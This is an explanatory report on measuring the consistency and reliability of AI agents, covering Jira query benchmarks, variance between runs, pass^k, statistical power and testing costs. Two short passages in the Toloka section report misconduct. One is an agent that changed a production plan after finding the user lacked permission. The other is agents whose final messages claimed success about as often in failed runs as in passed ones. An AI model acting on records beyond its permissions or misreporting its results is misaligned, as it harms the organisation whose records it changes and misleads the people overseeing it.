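### The tracker changes too

Even a perfectly repeatable model would give different answers on a live tracker, because people keep working in it.

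Some searches can return different results even when nobody has edited an issue, because their date ranges depend on the current day. On December 1, a search for `updated >= -90d` goes back to September 2. A week later, it goes back only to September 9, so an issue last edited on September 5 no longer appears.

A benchmark can mark a correct agent wrong when a value has been renamed. Suppose an administrator renames the component "Core: QString and Unicode" to "Core: Strings". An agent that looks up the component will find the new name and write a correct query. If the gold query still contains the old name, it will return an error or an empty list, which will not match the agent's result. Using the component's ID number in the gold query would avoid this problem.

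Ordinary edits do less harm if the tester runs the gold query and the model's query moments apart, so that both search almost the same records, than if the tester saved the correct list a month earlier. Edits can also make comparisons between models tested on different days unfair, since a wrong query may return the right issues by coincidence one day but not the next.

Edits to the tracker can also change what the agent does next. If its first search finds three issues, it may stop and return them. But if a colleague has just closed all three, the same search may find nothing and the agent may loosen the query. The model then receives different input, so temperature 0 would not keep its output the same even without rounding errors.

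### What a snapshot fixes

A snapshot is a frozen copy of the tracker's records, like the one Frank and colleagues used for Jackal. With a snapshot, every model searches the same issues and component list, whichever day the test takes place. Researchers can also use it later to test a new model.

Relative dates still depend on today's date when a query runs on a snapshot, so the tester has to set the copy's clock back to the day the copy was made. Alternatively, the tester can replace relative dates with fixed ones in both the gold query and the model's query before running them. If the tester changes only the gold query, the model's query will still count back from today.

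The date in the agent's instructions also needs to match the copy's. Otherwise, an agent asked for issues "since last month" will work out the wrong month.

With the records and the clock fixed, any difference between two runs must come from the agent or the software that runs it. On a live tracker, the tester can learn some of this by saving each query and its results. If a saved query now returns a different list, the records or the date range have changed. If the agent writes a different query, the agent's output has changed.

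A snapshot becomes less like the live tracker over time because it lacks the latest releases, components and issues. A company that uses a snapshot to choose a model should therefore replace it occasionally. Scores from the old and new snapshots would not be directly comparable unless the company tested at least one model on both.

In everyday work, the list of issues should change as people open and close them, so only the query needs to stay the same. For a weekly report, the model can write the query once, and the team can check it and save it in Jira. Jira can then run the saved query each week without a language model.

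## What a single run can show

In Murali and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-5.2 answered 65.9% of the 1,000 requests correctly without tools and 67.0% as an agent. The model attempted each request only once in each condition, so the difference of 11 requests may be due to the tools or to chance. Repeated tests of other agents show how much a score can vary by chance, and a few standard formulas show which of the Jira results are too large for chance to explain.

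### Ten runs of the same test

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. An agent has to change the code to resolve each issue, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

The three models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and Devstral-2. Each ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's makers recommend. Each of these 12 configurations ran ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

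The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
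| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The widest gap was at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 with nano-agent scored from 60.6% to 66.6%, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either figure.

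The spread was not smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six rows, so there is no sign that temperature 0 makes scores more stable. These results don't prove that it makes them less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs could easily be off by a quarter.

Setting the temperature to 0 made one model much worse. DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, and its score with R2E-Gym fell by 15.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The other two models scored about the same at both temperatures. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability still won't get a repeatable score, and may measure a weaker agent than the one people would use.

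Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 only delayed the divergence, moving the median position of the first different token from 5 to 56.

In one case at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the pagination code in Django, a web framework. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then planned to search for the relevant code by name, and the other to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

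### Do short Jira queries vary as much?

No one appears to have repeated the Jackal experiments to measure how much the results vary between runs, but there are reasons to expect less variation than with the coding agents. The Jira agents made 1.3 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 31 for the coding agents, so a small early difference has fewer steps in which to grow. Outputs can also differ in their text and be equally correct. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0, and every version worked.

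A coding agent that starts badly has time to recover, but most of the Jira agents returned their first query as their answer. If that query searched the description instead of the summary, the answer was probably wrong.

The closest evidence comes from SQL. Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, had GPT-4.1 answer 127 database questions 100 times each. They measured consistency as the share of a question's runs that had the more common outcome, whether correct or incorrect, so a question the model always got wrong counted as perfectly consistent. Average consistency was 95% on a public benchmark, and 84% and 94% on questions from two companies. They do not report the sampling temperature.

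These figures bound how much a total score would vary between runs. If a share $c$ of the runs on one request agree, the variance of its result is $c(1-c)$. Over 1,000 requests, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 0.7 points if average consistency is 95%, and 1.2 points if it is 84%. That is large enough to matter when judging a gain of 1.1 points.

Other repeated tests range from very stable to very unstable. In *MemCode* (2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations six times at temperature 0, and its scores stayed within 0.84 points of each other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6 over three complete reruns of agents that use tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 evaluations of the same set-up on LiveMCPBench,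 a test of MCP tools. A language model grades the answers in that test, and its inconsistency accounts for part of the spread. Jackal avoids this problem by comparing sets of issues.

### Succeeding once or every time

An average score of 70% could mean that an agent always answers the same seven requests in ten, or that it answers every request seven times in ten. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed, help distinguish these cases. With one attempt, both equal the success rate, pass@1.

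Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from repeated runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task $m$ times, with $s$ successes and $f$ failures. The estimates for that task are:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{f}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{s}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The term $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $m$ runs. The first formula subtracts the share of those picks that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. The figure for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

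Suppose an agent gets a Jira request right in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. Only one contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. The agent will almost certainly find the right issues if it gets three tries, but a user who asks on three different days will probably get a wrong list at least once.

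Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same quality every time. A Jira search usually belongs in the second group, because a user who gets five different lists can't run tests to find out which one is right, as a programmer can with five attempts at a piece of code.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. This agent's gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is therefore 37.4 points. The introduction to Bjarnason and colleagues' paper gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5.

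Raising the average score to the fifth power gives the correct pass^5 only if all tasks are equally hard. DeepSWE-preview solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so this method gives 0.5%, far below the measured 15.5%. Agentic Jackal has only one attempt per request in each condition, so its results can't be used to calculate either measure for any $k$ above 1.

### Two sources of error

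An agent's score might have been different if the agent had run the same tasks again, or if the researchers had picked different tasks. Ten runs of SWE-Bench-Verified show only the first kind of variation, because every run uses the same 500 tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Let $x_i$ be the agent's true success rate on question $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its result on that question from one run to the next. With $n$ questions and one run, the variance of the score is:

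$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the run. When every answer is either right or wrong and the score is $p$, the two terms add up to about $p(1-p)$, which gives a simple formula for the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one):

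$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This already includes both kinds of variation, so a tester can calculate it from a single run. But a single run can't show how much of the error comes from each kind.

Repeated runs can separate the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the standard error formula gives 2.1 points on 500 tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Because variances add, the choice of tasks must account for about another 1.5 points, so each source contributes roughly half of the variance.

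A lower temperature doesn't necessarily reduce the total variance. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where a model's chance of choosing the right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the answer it favours, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run. This removes the variation between runs but makes scores vary more from question to question, and the standard error of a single run stays the same. Repeating the test also no longer helps, whereas averaging many runs at temperature 1 could have removed two-thirds of the variance.

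Real models behave similarly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Variation between runs contributed more error than the choice of questions at 0.8 and less at 0.2, but the total error was about the same.

### Which Jira gains are larger than chance?

For a score of 63% on 1,000 requests, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 points. The difference between two scores has more error than either score. If the two sets of results were independent, it would be:

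$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

That comes to about 2.2 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. The table shows the results of this test for both of Murali and colleagues' experiments. The second experiment, on the value-lookup tool JiraAnchor, had 217 requests, though apparently only 187 for Gemini 3 Flash.

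| Model | Gain as an agent | In standard errors | Gain from JiraAnchor | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.2 | 3.9 | +13.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +3.0 | 1.4 | +21.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +2.2 | 1.0 | +31.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.9 | 0.9 | +10.5 | 2.4 |
| Pixtral Large | +1.7 | 0.8 | +28.9 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.1 | 0.5 | +28.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.1 | 0.5 | +27.1 | 6.0 |
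| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.6 | −0.3 | +18.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.9 | −0.4 | +26.1 | 5.7 |

In the first experiment, only Gemini 3 Flash's gain is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5. The tools may still have had an effect of that size, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

All nine gains from JiraAnchor pass, although the test was less than a quarter of the size. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest gain, at 2.4 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, but the unhelpful instruction in the baseline could account for part of them.

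The results for each style of request are much less certain. With about 250 requests per style, the standard error of a difference can reach 4.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash's gain of 17.3 points on short requests is still clear, as is Pixtral Large's gain of 12.6 points on literal ones. Since Pixtral Large almost never revised a query, the new instructions are a more likely cause of its gain than luck.

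Most of the other changes are small enough to be chance. Five models did worse on long requests as agents, by 2.4 to 3.5 points, and Murali and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes spoiled correct queries. But the standard error here is 3.6 points at 80% accuracy, so these drops may also be chance. With JiraAnchor, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49 to 44 correct answers out of 62 on fix versions, which is also only about one standard error.

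### Comparing the same requests

These calculations treat the two sets of results as if they came from different requests, but each model answered the same requests with and without tools. Comparing the results request by request is a more sensitive test. Some requests are easy in both conditions and others are too hard in both, and the paired comparison removes these differences in difficulty between requests from the error.

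If $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results, the standard error of a paired difference is:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points to 1.5, about the same as the standard error of one score. Wang found this to be typical across many tests and pairs of models. By that rule, Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 3.0 points would be borderline significant, and a gain of 1.1 points would still be well short of significance.

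The actual correlation could be higher here, because each comparison involves one model with two sets of instructions instead of two different models. Murali and colleagues have released the agents' transcripts and evaluation results, so other researchers could match the requests and measure the correlation without rerunning any model.

The sign test is one suitable method. It ignores requests with the same result in both conditions and counts the rest as newly right or newly wrong. If the tools made no difference, each counted request would be like the toss of a fair coin.

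For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published scores are enough, without the transcripts, to show that the gain of 1.1 points is not significant at the usual 5% level. The model got 11 more requests right overall, but the changes by style were about +10, −6, +11 and −4. At least 21 requests must have gone from wrong to right, and at least 10 from right to wrong. A split that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7% of the time, and any further changes in both directions would weaken the evidence for a real gain.

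GPT-5.2 also got 11 more requests right, but its changes by style were about +10, +2, −1 and 0, so far fewer of its results may have changed. The gain would be statistically significant if 18 requests became right and 7 became wrong, but not if 40 became right and 29 became wrong. The transcripts could show which case is closer to the truth.

They could also settle how independent the requests are. Jackal has four wordings of every gold query, and Murali and colleagues do not make clear whether their 1,000 requests come from 1,000 gold queries or from 250 queries in all four wordings. Requests that share a gold query tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than requests from different queries. Miller reports that accounting for similar groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages. In the worst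 case for Jackal, the standard error would double, and even Gemini 3 Flash's gain in the table would fall just short of significance.

The transcripts can't show whether the tools changed the result of a particular request. With only one attempt in each condition, a request that the agent would get right half the time can look the same as one that the tools fixed.

### Are nine models better than one?

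Seven of the nine models improved in the first experiment, though most of the gains are small. The sign test can also be applied to models, and here the result seems to support the tools only weakly, because nine tosses of a fair coin give at least seven heads or at least seven tails about 18% of the time.

Even 18% probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The coin calculation assumes that each model is a separate experiment, but all nine answered the same requests with the same new instructions. If the sample happened to contain many requests with the word "unresolved", which the agents' instructions explained, several models would gain for the same reason. A different sample might have shown no gain for any of them.

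The same problem affects the average gain of 2.0 points. If the nine gains were independent, averaging them would reduce the unpaired standard error from about 2.2 points to 0.7, and the average would be clearly above zero. If they were perfectly correlated, averaging would not reduce the error, and the gain would be less than one standard error. The actual correlation is somewhere in between, and it can't be worked out from the published totals. The average gain of 23 points from JiraAnchor is about five standard errors even if the gains are perfectly correlated.

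Such statistics also don't account for systematic differences between two conditions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under the loosest limits on computing resources than under the strictest. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. A Jira search needs little memory, but time limits, rate limits or edits to the live tracker could similarly favour one condition, and extra requests would not correct for that.

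### How many runs would be enough?

Suppose a tester runs two agents $n$ times each on the same tasks, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each agent's average score then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the test would detect it only half the time, because luck would push the measurement below the line as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% power, the true difference $\Delta$ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

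$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} \geq 1.96 + 0.84$$

Solving for the number of runs gives:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The typical standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' test was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes only 2. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run of each agent, which is far too few on a test like this one.

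Jackal would need fewer runs, because variation between runs shrinks as a test gets longer. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 1.1 on 1,000 equally variable ones, so detecting a 1-point difference would take 18 runs instead of 36. If Jira requests were as consistent as Anavi and colleagues' public SQL questions, about eight runs would be enough.

Repeating the same requests only shows whether one agent is better on those requests. A company wants to know which agent will be better on requests its staff have not made yet, and testing new requests helps more with that than repeating old ones. Suppose the company can run 10,000 attempts, and half of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same request, as it did for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. Running 1,000 requests ten times each gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared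 with 0.5 for running 10,000 different requests once each.

By the same reasoning, and using Wang's rule for paired results, Murali and colleagues' first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if it was at least 4.3 points. Only Gemini 3 Flash gained that much. Reliably detecting a gain of 1.1 points would take about 15,000 requests in each condition. Jackal has 100,000, but the researchers used only 1,000 because of cost and Jira rate limits. At 32 seconds each, 15,000 agent runs in sequence would take more than five days for one model.

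A tester who can run fewer attempts could use most of them on new requests and repeat a few hundred requests five or ten times each. The new requests would give the more accurate score, and the repeats would show how often a user gets the same answer twice.

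## Consistency under repetition, rewording and faults

An agent that gets 80% of requests right may be safe to leave unsupervised on most of its work or on none of it, depending on whether it repeatedly fails the same requests. Suppose a team gives two agents the same 100 requests every week for five weeks. Each week, the first fails the same 20, while the second has a 20% chance of failing each request.

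| | Always fails the same fifth | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests right in an average week | 80 | 80 |
| Requests right in all five weeks | 80 | 33 |
| Requests wrong at least once | 20 | 67 |
| Accuracy after week one, if a person takes over every request that failed | 100% | 80% |

Both agents make about 100 mistakes in the five weeks. In one week, the team can find the requests that the first agent gets wrong and give them to a person. This doesn't work with the second agent, because any of the remaining requests could fail next week.

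Taking the majority answer from five attempts at each request raises the second agent's accuracy to about 94% but leaves the first agent's at 80%. This method works for searches but not for changes, because five attempts to create an issue could leave five issues in the tracker.

People rarely repeat a request exactly, so an agent also needs to handle the same kind of task with different details. Bechard and colleagues tested agents on ten versions of each of 33 kinds of ServiceNow task. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent completed all ten versions of 15 kinds of task, while the browser agent did so for only five, although the two interfaces had similar average success across models. With the two Claude models, the browser agent was more consistent than the terminal agent. The agents with named tools never completed all ten versions of any kind of task.

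### How Princeton scores reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it repeats a task.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence in its work matches how often it is right.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy remains when someone rewords the task, tools fail or data arrives in a different format.
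- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and how much harm that does.

The newest version of their study, from 2026, covers 15 agents. Six are from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5 and two settings of GPT-5.2), four are from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), and five are from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). The most recent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026.

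The agents attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known faults and 165 questions from GAIA, a test that can require browsing the web, running code and reading files. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for models that allowed it.

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. In the example above, the first agent would score 1, and the second would score 0.36 over many runs. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

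The predictability score uses the agent's confidence, which the agent rates from 0 to 100 after each task. If $c_i$ is that rating divided by 100, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$.

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

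### Has reliability really lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both tests, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability.

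The table shows three of the agents on τ-bench, using results from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and release | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
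| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how the scores are calculated. Claude 3 Haiku failed four-fifths of the time but scored 0.70 for reliability, because it failed consistently and rewording hardly lowered its accuracy. That high starting score left later models less room to improve on reliability.

Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference in reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, and it depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise just from making fewer mistakes. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be the gain in accuracy counted again.

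Outcome consistency is closer to what an employer needs to know. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.761, GPT-5.2 scores 0.795 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.829. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores and the accuracies in the table all fit three runs of 26 tasks, and none fits five. If each task was run three times, the scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in some runs and failed in others on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five.

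GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than GPT-5.2 but still unpredictable on about a fifth of the tasks. A difference of one task is too small to show whether consistency improved.

Older reports of this work give lower consistency scores because the first version used a faulty formula, which gave a task zero whenever its runs disagreed. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, described scores of 30% to 75% in that version. With the corrected formula, the scores on Princeton's tracker range from 55% to 87%, but the researchers' main conclusion is the same.

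Agents on these tests are far from accurate enough to make a separate reliability score unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently accurate agent would not need one, since an agent that never fails is also consistent, but they estimate that high-stakes unsupervised work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

### Rewording the request

To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

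GPT-5.5 scored 1 on τ-bench, so rewording did not reduce its accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 because its accuracy fell from 60% to about 53%. Several models lost more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run a completely different web search, while an airline's tools give it fewer ways to make mistakes.

These rewrites kept all the information in the original. Jackal's paraphrases were written to avoid the tracker's own terms, and the same calculation for them gives only 0.19 (17.1% accuracy on paraphrases divided by 89.3% on literal requests). A high score for handling typos is therefore no evidence that an agent can find a component from a loose description.

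### When tools fail

Most agents also scored close to 1 when the researchers made tools fail, but that test was easier than it sounds. A fault occurred on 20% of tool calls, in the form of timeouts, server errors, rate limits and similar problems. According to the published pseudocode, the software then retried the call up to three times before telling the agent anything. The retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so the share of calls on which the agent saw a fault was only:

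$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 2\%$$

The scores mostly show that retrying works, which any application connected to Jira could do without a language model.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, let the faults reach the agent and combined them with repetition and rewording. The result is what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{share of tasks on which all } k \text{ runs succeed}$$

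Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount of rewording and $\lambda$ is the level of faults. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the request uses synonyms, different date formats or a different order. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it can also contain irrelevant details or a correction partway through. At $\lambda = 0.2$, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong. The surface can reveal when an agent handles odd wording and timeouts separately but fails when they occur together.

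The experiment was small. It used 20 invented tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model ran in two agent designs and attempted each task twice under every combination of conditions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o did about as well but cost 82 times as much. Gupta reports that Gemini completed 84.0% of tasks twice in a row under both rewording and faults. But that condition had only 40 pairs of runs, which can't yield 84.0%, since 33 successful pairs would give 82.5% and 34 would give 85%.

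The study is also too small to rank types of fault. Gupta concludes that rate limits did the most damage, but 75 of 80 runs succeeded with rate limits, compared with 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with timeouts alone. Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but that advice needs much more evidence than this study provides.

### Five runs on enterprise tasks

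The largest repeated test on office software comes from Toloka, a company that sells evaluations of AI agents. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports 75,172 runs across 18 models, with a target of five runs per task. The tasks cover seven kinds of business, including airlines, logistics and a bank's HR desk. A program compares the final records with an expert's answer, and a run fails if any graded field is wrong.

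GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 52% of tasks in all five runs, the highest share of any model. For most models, this share was 11 to 23 points lower than their success rate on single runs.

By July 2026, Toloka's *Kimi K3 solves the task once. Not five times in a row* listed results for 40 models on 834 tasks. Claude Fable 5 led, solving 60.9% of tasks in all five runs. Toloka also divided each model's five-run score by its single-run success rate. The result was 83% for Fable 5, 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for Kimi K3. In the opening example, it would be 100% for the agent that always fails the same tasks and 41% for the agent that fails at random.

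Kimi K3 had mixed results when asked to change a production plan. In three of five runs, it checked the user's role, found that the user lacked permission and stopped. In the other two, it made the same check but changed the plan anyway. In another task, it was supposed to open a support case for an employee. It did so in two runs, but in the other three it gave correct advice without opening a case.

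These models failed some tasks every time and others only sometimes, so they differ somewhat from both of the agents described at the start. Upgrades mainly helped with the inconsistent failures. Across the upgrades that de la Gueronniere compared, the new version reliably solved 16% to 49% of the tasks on which the old version had mixed results, but only 1% to 7% of those the old version had always failed.

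When a GPT or Claude model had mixed results on a task and failed at least twice, it made the same error in every failed run about 74% of the time. De la Gueronniere's conclusion that retries and majority votes don't fix such errors is too strong. In the article's main example, GPT-5.5 correctly classified a refund as full or partial in three of five runs, so a majority vote would have chosen the correct answer. Voting fails when the same wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

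The agents' own reports were little help in finding failures. For 16 of the 18 models, the share of final messages claiming success differed by less than five percentage points between passed and failed runs. Asking for a confidence rating may work better. In Princeton's test, GPT-5.5 gave the successful run a higher rating than the failed one in 72% of comparisons, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 57%. Chance would give 50%.

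Some of Toloka's answer keys may be wrong. On 187 tasks, at least 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the expert's. Removing these tasks raises the leading models' scores by 12 to 14 points. Faulty keys could also partly explain the finding that models from different companies often make identical mistakes. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

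The general level of the scores is plausible, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, tested models on a different set of enterprise tasks, also graded by checking the final records. Fable 5 led there too, with an average success rate of 51%.

### What repetition costs

Toloka's first study cost about $42,000, which few companies would spend to test a Jira agent, but most of that money went to comparing 18 models on hundreds of tasks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that five runs of one task cost $4.24 with Fable 5 and $0.40 with DeepSeek V4, or about 85 cents and 8 cents per run.

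Suppose a company has 200 test requests for its tracker agent, of which 150 are searches and 50 change records. At Toloka's prices, which are probably too high for a simple search, the model would cost:

| Test plan | Runs | Fable 5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request once | 200 | $170 | $16 |
| Searches once, changes ten times | 650 | $551 | $52 |
| Every request five times | 1,000 | $848 | $80 |
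| Every request five times in each of three wordings, with and without faults | 6,000 | $5,088 | $480 |

Staff time will probably cost more than any of the first three plans. Someone has to write the requests, work out the correct results and build a copy of the tracker that resets after each run. That work is much the same whether the agent runs once or ten times.

Repeating the last plan every month would cost about $61,000 a year for Fable 5, compared with about $6,600 for the second plan. Retesting is worthwhile because a new model can be worse at a particular job. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 tasks, and every matched version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than its GPT-5.5 counterpart. On tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong values written to the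 records.

Mistakes like these are a good reason to use most of the repeats on requests that change records, because a wrong search leaves the tracker unchanged. A search that automatically triggers a change should get as many repeats as the change itself.

Ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing an error that happens a fifth of the time, compared with 67% for five runs and 20% for one. Having the agent close ten different duplicate issues, some with casual wording and one or two with a failed tool call, would test more than having it close the same issue ten times. But a single failure could then be due to the details, the wording or chance, so the tester would have to rerun that case to find out which.

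Even ten runs will usually miss a rare error. If an agent closes the wrong issue once in 100 attempts, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of catching it, and it would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance. For changes that are hard to undo, it would be easier to have a person approve each one. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably a tenth of the time can still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but should not work alone.
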